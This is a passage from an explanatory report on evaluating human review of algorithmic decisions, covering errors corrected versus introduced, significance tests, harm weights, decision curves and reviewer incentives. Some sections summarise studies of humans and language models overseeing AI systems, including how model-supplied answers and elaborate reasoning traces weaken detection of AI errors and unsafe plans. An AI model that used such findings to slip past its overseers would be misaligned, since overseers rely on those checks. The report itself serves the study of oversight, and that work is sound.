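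If she instead waited for evidence of at least 19 to 1, she would correct about 226 errors and introduce 72, a net of 154 instead of 110. After the algorithm improved, a minimum of 49 to 1 would give 59 corrections and 22 introduced errors, a net reduction of 37 errors instead of a net increase of 76. Review can therefore still reduce errors when the algorithm is good, but the reviewer has to become more cautious as the algorithm improves, and she can do that only if someone tells her how often it is wrong.

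This guarantee holds only if p is accurate. A reviewer who is 70% sure but right only 40% of the time will add errors while believing that she is following the rule. The business forecasters described earlier suggest that such overconfidence is common. When there are more than two possible answers, the reviewer should override only if her own answer is more likely to be right than the algorithm's. Because the result holds only on average, she can still introduce more errors than she corrects in an unlucky month.

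### How certain the net figure is

The counts of 300 corrections and 190 introduced errors come from one batch of cases, and another batch would give slightly different numbers. *McNemar's test*, which *TRIAGE* describes as a method for comparing two classifiers on the same cases, is the standard way to judge whether the difference could be luck. Here one classifier is the algorithm alone and the other is the algorithm with its reviewer. The test leaves out the 9,510 cases where the reviewer neither corrected nor introduced an error, and checks whether the other 490 split more unevenly than a fair coin would likely split them.

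*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the usual statistic as the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum. Here it is 110/√490, or about 5, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the conventional 5% level. The square root, about 22, is also very nearly the standard error of the difference. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 43, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 67 to 153 net errors prevented.

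With the same rates in 1,000 cases, the office would see 30 corrections and 19 introduced errors. The net is 11, the standard error is 7, and the interval runs from about −3 to 25. Because the interval includes zero, the office can't tell whether its reviewer helps or does harm, even though she is as good as before. It would need about 3,200 cases at these rates to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. A small office may have to combine several years of cases, provided that neither the algorithm nor the reviewers change much over that time.

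When few cases change, the version of the test can determine whether the result is significant. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a study of 21 children in which eight changed status after a transplant, seven in one direction and one in the other. The usual statistic gives a p-value of 0.034 and an "exact" version gives 0.070, on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. They recommend a compromise called the *mid-p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and here gives 0.039. Over 9,595 test scenarios, its false alarm rate never exceeded the 5% allowed. The exact version was so cautious that it would often miss real differences.

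*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) applies the exact test to AI models that review AI-generated answers to 100 problems. Accuracy was 52% without review. It rose to 58% when a model reviewed its own work (p = 0.146) and to 64% when a model from a different family did so (p = 0.0005). These p-values imply that the gain of six came from nine repairs and three newly spoiled answers, while the gain of 12 came from 12 repairs and none spoiled. A net gain is easier to distinguish from luck when it is larger or when fewer changes go in the wrong direction.

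The interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the cases are independent. A reviewer who misreads one regulation may make the same error in 40 similar claims, which the formula counts as 40 separate pieces of evidence although they are closer to one. An interval based on the differences between reviewers, or between weeks, would be wider and would better reflect the uncertainty. If the office checked only a sample of its overrides, the interval also needs to include the uncertainty from scaling up. No interval can correct for a reference standard that is often wrong.

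### Face recognition under stricter settings

In the improved-algorithm example the reviewer's rates stayed the same, but changing the algorithm can also change the errors she has to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* using face recognition software, which scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match above a threshold. A stricter threshold lets through fewer false matches, but those that remain have higher similarity scores.

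The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of comparable accuracy on nearly nine million pairs of high-quality photographs and picked false matches at three security settings. At the loosest, an algorithm would wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and at the strictest between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs chosen using one algorithm, without knowing what it had decided. Nine pairs showed different people, three from each setting, and three showed the same person.

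Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest, so the correction rate, as defined here, fell from 91.5% to 79%. (The share of false matches missed more than doubled, which the paper incorrectly describes as detection dropping by more than half.) Sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24, and at the strictest setting it ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on the algorithm. Two products with similar accuracy may therefore give their reviewers tasks of quite different difficulty.

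A stricter setting still leaves fewer false matches after review, because it cuts them a hundredfold, which far outweighs the rise in the share that reviewers miss. Reviewers contribute less, however, because they have fewer errors to find and catch a smaller share of them.

The evidence on the errors reviewers introduce is much weaker. The volunteers accepted only 67% of the genuine matches. Treating this as a false override rate of 33% would put the break-even point between 27% and 29%, so review would add errors overall unless more than a quarter of the matches were false. But the researchers used the three lowest-scoring genuine matches for each algorithm, just six different pairs in all, which were probably among the hardest to recognise. They counted "I am not sure" as "different people", and they acknowledge that showing nine non-matching pairs out of 12 may have inclined people towards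 answering "different people". The study therefore provides no usable estimate of how often people would reject ordinary genuine matches.

Edakoth and colleagues conclude that human review can significantly reduce false matches, and their data support that. Whether it reduces total errors depends on where the software is used and on the missing rate, which is how often reviewers reject genuine matches. If ten of 10,000 matches at an airport gate were false, reviewers might catch eight or nine of them, but rejecting even 1% of the genuine matches would wrongly stop about 100 travellers. In a police search, comparing one photograph with a million others at a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 would produce about ten false matches and at most a few true ones. The same reviewers could reject a large share of those true matches and still remove far more errors than they added.

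According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), a study of nearly 4,000 people found wide variation in the ability to tell faces apart. The people who were best at it were also the most likely to see similarities the way the algorithms did. Good reviewers and good software may therefore be fooled by some of the same lookalikes, though agreement about similarity does not prove it.

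An average can hide differences between reviewers. Suppose two people share the 10,000 cases equally at e = 5%. One corrects 70% of errors and spoils 1% of right outputs, while the other corrects 50% and spoils 3%. Together they correct 60% and spoil 2%, as before, and prevent a net 110 errors. But the first prevents a net 128 or so, and the second adds about 18. Such differences also exist outside laboratories, as shown by the minority of judges who made better decisions than the algorithm. However, measuring each reviewer separately takes many more cases than measuring the whole office, and a reviewer can easily look bad by chance.

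### Why the net should never stand alone

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who check the behaviour of AI systems, shows how much a net figure can hide. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with known answers. The tasks included judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying, and answering questions of fact. Three people answered each item, and the researchers took the most common answer as the human one and compared it with the answer from Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic.

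People were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but often on different items. Replacing each of Sonnet's answers with the human one would have corrected 12.7 errors in every 100 items and introduced 15.5, a net loss of 2.8. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right on 78% of the items.

Other people judged the same items with help from Sonnet, which gave them up to three candidate answers to choose from, with short reasons. The figures for aided people in the first two rows below follow from their accuracy in the last three.

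| Percentage of items | People unaided | People shown candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right, model wrong | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| People wrong, model right | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Net from using the human answer | −2.8 | −3.6 |
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| People's accuracy where the model was right | 76.3 | 83.6 |
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5 | 61.7 |

Help barely changed people's overall accuracy or the net number of errors corrected minus errors introduced. People who had help corrected barely half as many of the model's errors, but made up for it by agreeing with the model more often when it was right. On two of the sets of items, when Sonnet's favoured candidate was wrong and another was right, people choosing from its list picked the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time. A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split a task into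 parts and filled in most of them, raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%, but their accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The loss matters most where people are supposed to be a safeguard. When detailed plans were unsafe, people judged 89.7% of them correctly without help, 81.2% when shown candidate answers, and 84.9% with the second kind of help. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop.

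These figures do not measure overrides directly, because the unaided people answered without seeing the model's answer. People who saw it would probably depart from it less often, and so would both correct and introduce fewer errors. The researchers chose items that were difficult for models, so the 34.7% error rate is no guide to error rates in ordinary use. They also ran the aided and unaided conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some of the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% may therefore reflect differences between the participants.

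Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes they caught in their own data that anyone counting errors could make. On one set of questions, the unaided group had about seven answers per item and the aided groups about three. A majority of seven is more often right than a majority of three, so help looked worse than it was. On another set, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of Gemini's help.

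Reviewers can also get better at catching errors without any change in overall accuracy. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people questioned an AI about difficult problems on which it was right 75% of the time. Some of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage but made people more accurate where the AI was wrong. An agency that mainly wants reviewers to catch errors might adopt this method, but would reject it if the agency looked only at overall accuracy.

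A report on review should therefore give the number of errors corrected and the number introduced beside the net figure and its interval. For the 10,000-case office, that means 300 corrected, 190 introduced and a net of 110 prevented, with an interval of 67 to 153. Another office could reach the same net with 110 corrections and no introduced errors, in which case its reviewers probably override too seldom. A third could reach it with 480 corrections and 370 introduced errors, and that office should tell its reviewers to leave more outputs alone.

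## Weighting errors by the harm they do

The counts so far give every error the same weight, but few agencies consider all errors equally bad. Paying a fraudster costs public money, while refusing an honest claimant can leave a family unable to pay for food or rent. Human review can therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm, if it corrects many mild errors and introduces a few serious ones.

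### The 10,000 cases, split by direction

Suppose that 1,000 of the office's 10,000 cases call for action. A *miss*, or false negative, is a failure to act on one of these cases. A *false flag*, or false positive, is action on one of the other 9,000. The algorithm misses 100 cases and wrongly flags 400, for the same total of 500 errors as in the earlier example. The reviewer again corrects 300 errors and introduces 190, but her changes are split very unevenly between misses and false flags.

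| | Misses | False flags | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the algorithm alone | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Corrections | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Introduced errors | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| Errors in final decisions | 140 | 250 | 390 |
| Net errors prevented | −40 | 150 | 110 |

The reviewer clears 70% of the false flags but finds only 20% of the misses, and she also clears 60 cases that the algorithm had rightly flagged. Total errors fall by 110, but that figure combines 150 fewer false flags with 40 more misses. This might be a good trade in a benefits office, but in a clinic that screens scans for tumours, it would mean 40 more patients with an undetected cancer in return for 150 fewer needless follow-up tests.

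### The weighted net

A *harm weight* is a number saying how bad one kind of error is compared with another. If a false flag counts as 1 and a miss counts as w, then:

weighted net = w × (misses corrected − misses introduced) + (false flags corrected − false flags introduced)

The result is measured in false flags. For the office it is w × (20 − 60) + (280 − 130), or 150 − 40w. With equal weights the gain is 110, as before. If a miss is twice as bad as a false flag, the gain is 70, and if it is ten times as bad, review does net harm equal to 250 false flags. The gain is zero when w is 150/40, or 3.75, and above that this reviewer does net harm.

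The relative harm of a miss and a false flag matters only when review reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Review helps if it reduces both and does harm if it increases both, whatever the weights. If the office had ended up with 40 fewer misses and 150 more false flags, review would have helped only if a miss were more than 3.75 times as bad as a false flag.

A reviewer of a yes-or-no output can clear a flag or add one, and each action also has its own break-even point. By clearing flags, this reviewer removes 280 false flags and adds 60 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 4.7 times as bad as a false flag. By adding flags, she removes 20 misses and adds 130 false flags, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 6.5 times as bad. Between those two ratios, both actions do net harm.

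Giving misses more weight makes the total more uncertain. Each false flag the reviewer corrects or introduces changes the total by 1, and each miss changes it by w. She corrected or introduced 410 false flags and 80 misses, so the standard error is the square root of 410 + 80w². At w = 2, review gains the equivalent of 70 false flags, with a 95% interval from 17 to 123. At w = 9, it does harm equal to 210 false flags, with an interval from 47 to 373. The break-even weight is also uncertain, because the interval includes zero for weights from about 2.3 to 7. An office that thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false flag can't yet tell from these 10,000 cases whether its reviewer helps.

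### Net benefit

Medical researchers do the same sum in a different form. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because the usual measures of a prediction model's accuracy do not address what happens to patients. Their method starts from a question that doctors can often answer more easily than "how much worse is a miss?", namely how likely a disease must be before they would act on it. If that risk is p, then:

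net benefit = true positives per case − false positives per case × p/(1 − p)

Multiplying the number of needless actions by p/(1 − p) puts them in the same units as true positives, the cases that called for action and got it. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains why. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a profit P, and treating one who does not brings a loss L. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected profit, p × P, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p) × L, and the two are equal when p = L/(L + P). Someone who is indifferent at a risk of 10% therefore counts a miss as nine times as bad as a needless action.

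Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through an example of testing for prostate cancer. Of 100 men with a suspicious blood result, 25 have an aggressive tumour. Taking a tissue sample (a biopsy) from all 100 finds 25 tumours, with 75 needless biopsies. With a new marker, only 72 men would have a biopsy, which would find 22 tumours, with 50 needless biopsies. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one tumour has a p of 10%, so the net benefit per 100 men is 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for using the marker. Biopsying everyone is slightly better at this p, and the marker is better only when p is above about 11%.

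Using the marker avoids 25 needless biopsies but misses three more tumours, and the reviewer makes the same kind of exchange. Net benefit can therefore compare the algorithm alone with the algorithm and its reviewer, as though they were two tests on the same cases. The algorithm alone produces 900 true positives and 400 false positives, and with the reviewer there are 860 and 250. The two have the same net benefit when the 40 lost true positives equal the 150 avoided false positives times p/(1 − p). Then p/(1 − p) is 40/150, so p is 40/190, or about 21%. The ratio of 3.75 gives the same answer, because 1/(1 + 3.75) is also about 21%.

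| A miss is as bad as | Risk at which action becomes worthwhile (p) | Gain from review, in false flags avoided | Gain from review, in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 false flags | 67% | 130 | 260 |
| 1 false flag | 50% | 110 | 110 |
| 2 false flags | 33% | 70 | 35 |
| 3.75 false flags | 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 false flags | 10% | −210 | −23 |

The last two columns measure the same gain in different units, so they always lead to the same conclusion about whether review helps. A *decision curve* is a graph of net benefit against p, with one line for each option. For this office, the line for the algorithm alone would be higher when p is below 21%, and the line with the reviewer would be higher when p is above 21%. Vickers and colleagues advise choosing the option that does best across the whole range of p that a reasonable person could hold. The office would do better without this reviewer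 if that range were 5% to 20%, and with her if it were 25% to 50%.

Unequal weights change the earlier rule that a reviewer should override only if the output is more likely wrong than right. If a miss is w times as bad as a false flag, she should act on a case whenever the chance that it calls for action is above 1/(1 + w), whatever the algorithm recommended. When w is nine, she should clear a flag only if she is at least 90% sure it is wrong, but she should flag an unflagged case if there is more than a 10% chance that it calls for action. An instruction to "override when you are confident" would be wrong for both kinds of override.

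### Where the weights come from

Money is the most convenient source of weights, because agencies already keep accounts. The average DWP advance is about £570, so paying a fraudster costs the department roughly that much. But a wrong refusal would appear in the same accounts as a saving, even though the claimant may have to borrow or go without. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) describe the general hazard that an organisation may prefer the kind of error that harms other people instead of itself. They judge that denying food stamps, an American food benefit, to a family that needs them almost certainly does society more harm than giving them to a family that does not. On that judgement, a false flag is the worse error where a flag leads to refusal, and w is below 1.

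In medicine, researchers can derive weights from a treatment's effects on health. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. At that threshold, failing to treat a patient who needed the drug is nine times as bad as treating one who did not. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5% and the ratio would rise to 19. The weight on a miss therefore depends on how much good would come of acting on a flag, and is small when a flag would lead to nothing useful.

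The best-known stated ratios for weighing one kind of error against another come from criminal justice. Cofone and Strandburg cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. The criminologist and statistician Richard Berk has built such ratios into forecasting software. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) predicted which people under supervision in Philadelphia would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The probation department planned to give those people closer supervision and more services.

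Berk and colleagues asked the department's officials in several conversations how bad each kind of error would be. The officials saw a miss as very serious, but a false positive mainly as the expense of extra services, which "might be a good idea regardless". When pressed for a number, they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad. A weight of this kind was essential because only about 1% of the people went on to face these charges. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* notes that a forecast that flagged nobody would have been right almost 99% of the time but useless for preventing murders. The weighted forecast identified 43% of the people who later faced charges and correctly did not flag 93% of the others.

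A letter in reply, *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), checked the forecast against the officials' own ratio, which counts a miss as ten false positives. In the validation data, the forecast missed 198 of the 348 people who later faced charges and wrongly flagged 2,193 others, which is equivalent to 4,173 false positives. Flagging nobody would have missed all 348, equivalent to only 3,480. The forecast found 150 people and produced 2,193 false positives, so it beats flagging nobody only if a miss is more than 14.6 times as bad as a false positive. The letter suggested that the officials' ratio might be too low and did not recommend giving up the forecast. A higher ratio is plausible when the miss is a murder and the false positive is extra help.

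Berk has used different ratios for different decisions. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) counted a missed violent offender as eight false positives. As a result, the forecast flagged 28% of the white offenders as likely to be arrested for violence after release, and 85% of those flags were wrong. By contrast, *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) counted a wrong prediction that someone would skip court twice as heavily as a wrong prediction that they would appear.

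A cost ratio reported for such a forecast may compare how many errors of each kind it makes rather than how harmful they are. The 2020 paper calculates an "empirical cost ratio" of 7.4 to 1 by dividing the forecast's 11,246 false positives by its 1,527 misses. The algorithm in the 10,000-case office makes four false flags for every miss, but we can't tell from that whether anyone there thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false flag.

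All of these numbers came from researchers or officials, and none from the people the forecasts were about. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) discusses who should set the trade-off, and one answer is to survey the people affected. The questions can be concrete, such as how many claimants the office may wrongly refuse in order to stop one fraudulent payment of £570. People who have suffered one kind of error may care little about the other, so a survey should also reach victims of fraud, taxpayers or patients, depending on the decision.

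An analysis can use a range of risk thresholds rather than a single one. Vickers and colleagues show how a urologist might justify such a range. He would not biopsy a man whose risk of an aggressive tumour was below 5%, partly because biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of cases, and he could not imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses the same range for bleeding after tonsil surgery, with a similar justification. The bottom of the range is above the usual rate of bleeding, and the top is below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable.

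### Errors of the same kind that do different harm

Using a single weight for all misses assumes that the misses a reviewer corrects are, on average, as serious as those she introduces. This may well be untrue, since serious errors are usually easier to spot. Suppose she corrects 20 misses that are large frauds, each ten times as bad as a false flag, and introduces 60 that are small frauds, each twice as bad as a false flag. Her corrections prevent harm equal to 200 false flags, and her new misses cause harm equal to 120. Misses have risen by 40, but the harm from them has fallen by 80, and the weighted net is 230. If she instead caught the small frauds and let the large ones through, the counts would be the same but her review would be a serious failure. Where cases have amounts attached, evaluators can add up the amounts. Otherwise, a panel that isn't told whether the algorithm or the reviewer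 made each error can sort the errors into a few grades of severity.

The harm from a false flag also varies with what the agency does next. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* notes that a wrong prediction of reoffending can push someone further into the justice system, but can also just lead to supportive help they didn't need. If an agency borrows Philadelphia's ten-to-one ratio for a tool that decides who stays in jail, it is using a number that officials chose on the assumption that false positives did little harm.

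The weight of an error also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm if an appeal corrects it within a month, and 10 units if nobody ever does. If appeals correct 60% of wrong refusals, the average harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6. If they correct only 30%, it is 7.3. An agency that assumes every refused claimant will appeal therefore sets the weight too low. Death and wrongful imprisonment cannot be undone, and some people would refuse to trade them against any number of small inconveniences. For such errors, the agency can set a limit on them that review must not exceed, and apply the weighted net only to the rest.

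A total can also hide who the errors affect. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system with an overall error rate of 10% that is wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another. Review can create or widen such a gap. Suppose 8,000 of the office's cases come from one group and 2,000 from another, and one case in ten in each group calls for action.

| False flags | Larger group | Smaller group | Both |
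|---|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm alone | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Corrected by the reviewer | 230 | 50 | 280 |
| Introduced by the reviewer | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| In final decisions | 130 | 120 | 250 |

The office still has 150 fewer false flags after review, but only the larger group benefited, and the smaller group has 20 more than before. Before review, people in the smaller group whose cases called for no action were about a third more likely to get a false flag than such people in the larger group. After review, they are almost four times as likely.

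An agency could respond by giving errors in the smaller group a higher weight. This is sometimes justified, because vulnerable people may suffer more from the same mistake, as Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) suggests. But a weighted total would still let gains for one group offset losses in another. Counting errors separately for each group would show when this happens, although it takes more cases to give a clear answer. Cofone and Strandburg would treat a large gap between groups as a reason to demand an explanation from the organisation, not as proof of bias.

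### The cost of review and delay

Review takes staff time and often delays the decision, including in the great majority of reviewed cases, where the output was right. The earlier rule for checking form entries covers staff time but not delay.

Delay counts in the weighted net like any other harm. If waiting a day for a decision is a hundredth as bad as a false flag, delaying all 10,000 cases by a day for review does as much harm as 100 false flags. If misses and false flags are weighted equally, this reduces the gain from review from 110 to 10. If a miss is twice as bad as a false flag, it turns a gain of 70 into a loss of 30. Delaying only the 1,300 flagged cases would do as much harm as just 13 false flags.

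Analysts who use net benefit can subtract what Vickers and colleagues call *test harm*, which is 1 divided by the largest number of people a doctor would test to find one true case if the test were perfect. For a doctor who would order at most 30 scans, test harm is 1/30, or 0.033. For an office that would have staff check at most 500 cases to find one miss, it is 1/500, or 20 true positives in 10,000 cases. At a weight of 2, subtracting it would cut the gain from review from 35 true positives to 15.

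*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines all these losses in one sum to decide when an expert should check a prediction. Its software predicts days when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. The main scenario counts missing such a day as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as three, and an expert's review as one. If the expert never errs, a "safe" prediction should be checked when the chance that it is wrong is above 1%, and an alarm when that chance is above 33%.

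One policy that Yu and colleagues tested sent 93% of the software's errors to an expert, but the expert had to check three days in four, and the policy cost 1.24 units a day. Using no expert and setting the software's threshold to reflect the costs came to 0.60. The lowest-cost policy, at 0.42, sent the expert only the 31% of days on which the software was least confident. Yu and colleagues call the share of errors sent to review "cost-blind" because it weighs a miss and a false alarm equally. They describe the 100:3:1 cost ratio as an illustration, not a measurement, so they repeated the analysis with the cost of a miss set at values from 1 to 500.

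### Whether the weights are arbitrary

An agency can pick weights that make its reviewers look good, but leaving weights out doesn't avoid the choice, because a plain count gives a miss and a false flag a weight of 1 each. Few people would defend equal weights for murder forecasts or cancer scans. In the court-appearance paper, Berk makes the same point about standard statistical software, whose default settings treat the two errors as equally serious. He says this is usually inconsistent with what people who use the forecasts, or are affected by them, want.

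Vickers and colleagues add that anyone who uses a risk score already has a weight in mind, even if they have never stated it. A doctor who cannot say whether a 40% risk is high or low cannot use the score to make a decision. A benefits office that sets a threshold for flagging claims is also applying a weight.

An agency that chooses its weights after seeing the results can, within limits, get whatever verdict it wants. One protection is to fix the weights beforehand. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of software that recommends whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual sequence or outside it, reports the average cost of the software's decisions for a preset list of seven weights, from 0.1 to 9. A simpler protection is to publish the break-even ratio. A reader who learns that review does net harm once a miss is more than 3.75 times as bad as a false flag can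 apply her own values instead of the agency's. Someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad and someone who thinks it is fifty times as bad would also agree that this reviewer does net harm, despite their different values.

### A break-even ratio for machine overseers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much a break-even ratio can add to a pair of error rates. In the study, five language models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models also saw a *trace*, a written account of the steps that supposedly led to the recommendation, which ranged from nothing to a detailed walk-through. They could always see the evidence against a bad recommendation.

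In the version where the customer reviews did not name the restaurants, a detailed trace, compared with no trace, cut the share of flawed recommendations that the models accepted from 1.4% to 0% but raised the share of correct recommendations that they rejected from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer flawed recommendations accepted and 105 more correct ones rejected. The detailed trace is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a flawed recommendation is at least about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

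Even that figure is too favorable to the traces, because flawed outputs are rarely as common as correct ones. If 5% of recommendations were flawed, 1,000 recommendations would include 50 flawed and 950 correct ones. At the same rates, the traces would prevent 0.7 errors and add about 200 false alarms, so the break-even ratio would be about 285. The benefit is also uncertain, since 1.4% of the 285 judgments is only four errors.

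Detailed traces caused harm mainly in three of the models. One of them rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no trace and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one, while two models made by Anthropic changed much less. Naming the restaurant in each review cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three susceptible models. No people judged these recommendations, so the study cannot show how a caseworker would respond to a longer explanation.

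### The errors that reviewers get blamed for

Reviewers may weigh errors differently from the agency. Cofone and Strandburg list several reasons why a decision-maker might favour one kind of error, including that supervisors are less likely to notice it or that it brings fewer complaints. If refused claimants complain and nobody hears about undetected fraud, the reviewer in the 10,000-case office has a reason to clear doubtful flags, which could explain her 150 fewer false flags and 40 more misses.

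In probation, by contrast, the pressure is to overestimate risk. Berk and colleagues describe how judges and parole boards became extremely sensitive to crimes by people under supervision after the case of Willie Horton, a convicted felon, was an issue in the 1988 presidential election. A Pennsylvania Gazette feature on Berk's work makes the same point about a parolee who killed four people. Such a case can push officials to fill prisons with people who were no danger. Needless supervision does not make the news, which may be one reason probation officers who override a risk score tend to raise it.

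An algorithm's recommendation can change who gets the blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They saw the radiologist as more culpable if an AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes related work in which mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI. They were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

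McLaughlin and Spiess model this formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In their model, a person feels an extra loss when a decision turns out wrong and the machine had recommended the right one. Suppose that wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly accepting its output are equally harmful, but a reviewer feels twice as bad about the first. She then overrides only when she thinks the output is more than 67% likely to be wrong, instead of 50%. She accepts every output she thinks is between 50% and 67% likely to be wrong, although overriding those outputs would, on average, do less harm to the people affected.

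The best field evidence that personal consequences for the decision maker can change the mix of errors comes from professional tennis, where a machine reviews people. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call that a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, then settled the challenge on a large screen in front of the crowd. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 matches before the change with 589 after it. They could do this because Hawk-Eye had already been recording where balls landed.

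Once Hawk-Eye could overrule umpires, their error rate on balls landing within 100 millimetres of a line fell by 1.1 percentage points from about 14%, but after allowing for differences between points and matches, the researchers could not rule out luck. The change in the type of mistake was much clearer. The error rate rose by 8.5 points, or about a third, on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, because umpires were now more willing to call close balls in. It fell by four to eight points on balls that landed up to 40 millimetres in.

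Almog and colleagues trace the shift to an asymmetry in the rules. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge ends the point and gives it to the right player. If he wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped and cannot resume from the same position, so he must either replay the point or award it, often in front of an angry player. From the pattern of calls, the researchers estimate that umpires came to care 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. That estimate depends on a model of how umpires divide their attention, and the study compares earlier with later tournaments, without a control group that never had Hawk-Eye.

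The shift was not necessarily bad for the players. Of the balls that landed within 20 millimetres of a line, about 52% were in before the change, and umpires called 43% in. Afterwards 51% were in, and umpires called 49% in. They also moved towards calling balls in when they were out, a mistake that a challenge can fully correct. The umpires' wish to avoid embarrassment happened to push them towards the less harmful error, but a radiologist's fear of a lawsuit or a parole board's fear of a headline might not have that effect.

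## Why reports of caught errors overstate the value of review

An organisation that wants to show the worth of its reviewers will usually report the errors they caught. In the 10,000-case office, whose algorithm gets 5% of cases wrong, the reviewer corrected 300 of the 500 errors but also made 190 right outputs wrong, so errors fell to 390, a drop of 22%. The office might accurately report that reviewers caught 300 errors, 60% of the total, but many readers would take that to mean that review removed 60% of the errors.

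### The same headline at different error rates

In terms of the correction rate (c), the false override rate (f) and the algorithm error rate (e), the share of the algorithm's errors that review removes on balance is:

net reduction = c − f × (1 − e)/e

The headline gives only c, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. It omits the errors they introduce. As a share of the algorithm's errors, these equal the false override rate multiplied by the number of right outputs for each wrong one. In this office that is 2% × 19, or 38%, so review reduces errors by 60% − 38%, or 22%. A better algorithm produces more right outputs for each wrong one, so the omitted share grows while the headline stays the same. The table shows this for a reviewer who always corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones.

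| Algorithm error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Caught | Introduced | Errors after review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 160 | 960 | −52% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 180 | 580 | −42% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 (60%) | 190 | 390 | −22% |
| 2% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 196 | 276 | +38% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 198 | 238 | +138% |

An office that replaced its algorithm with a better one every few years could report each time that reviewers caught 60% of the algorithm's errors, even as the reviewers went from halving the total number of errors to more than doubling it.

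A reader who has only the headline can still work out how careful reviewers must be for review to help. At an error rate of 5%, reviewers cancel out their 300 corrections if they wrongly change one in 32 of the 9,500 correct outputs. At 2%, they cancel out their 120 corrections if they wrongly change one in 82. The reader can then ask whether the organisation has evidence that its reviewers are that careful.

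If the report also gives the number of overrides, and each decision has only two possible answers, the reader can find the number of introduced errors by subtracting corrections from overrides. With 490 overrides and 300 corrections, reviewers introduced 190 errors. This works only if someone other than the reviewers judged which overrides were right. If an office counted every override as a caught error, it would report 490 corrections, and the reader would calculate zero introduced errors.

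### Why introduced errors stay out of sight

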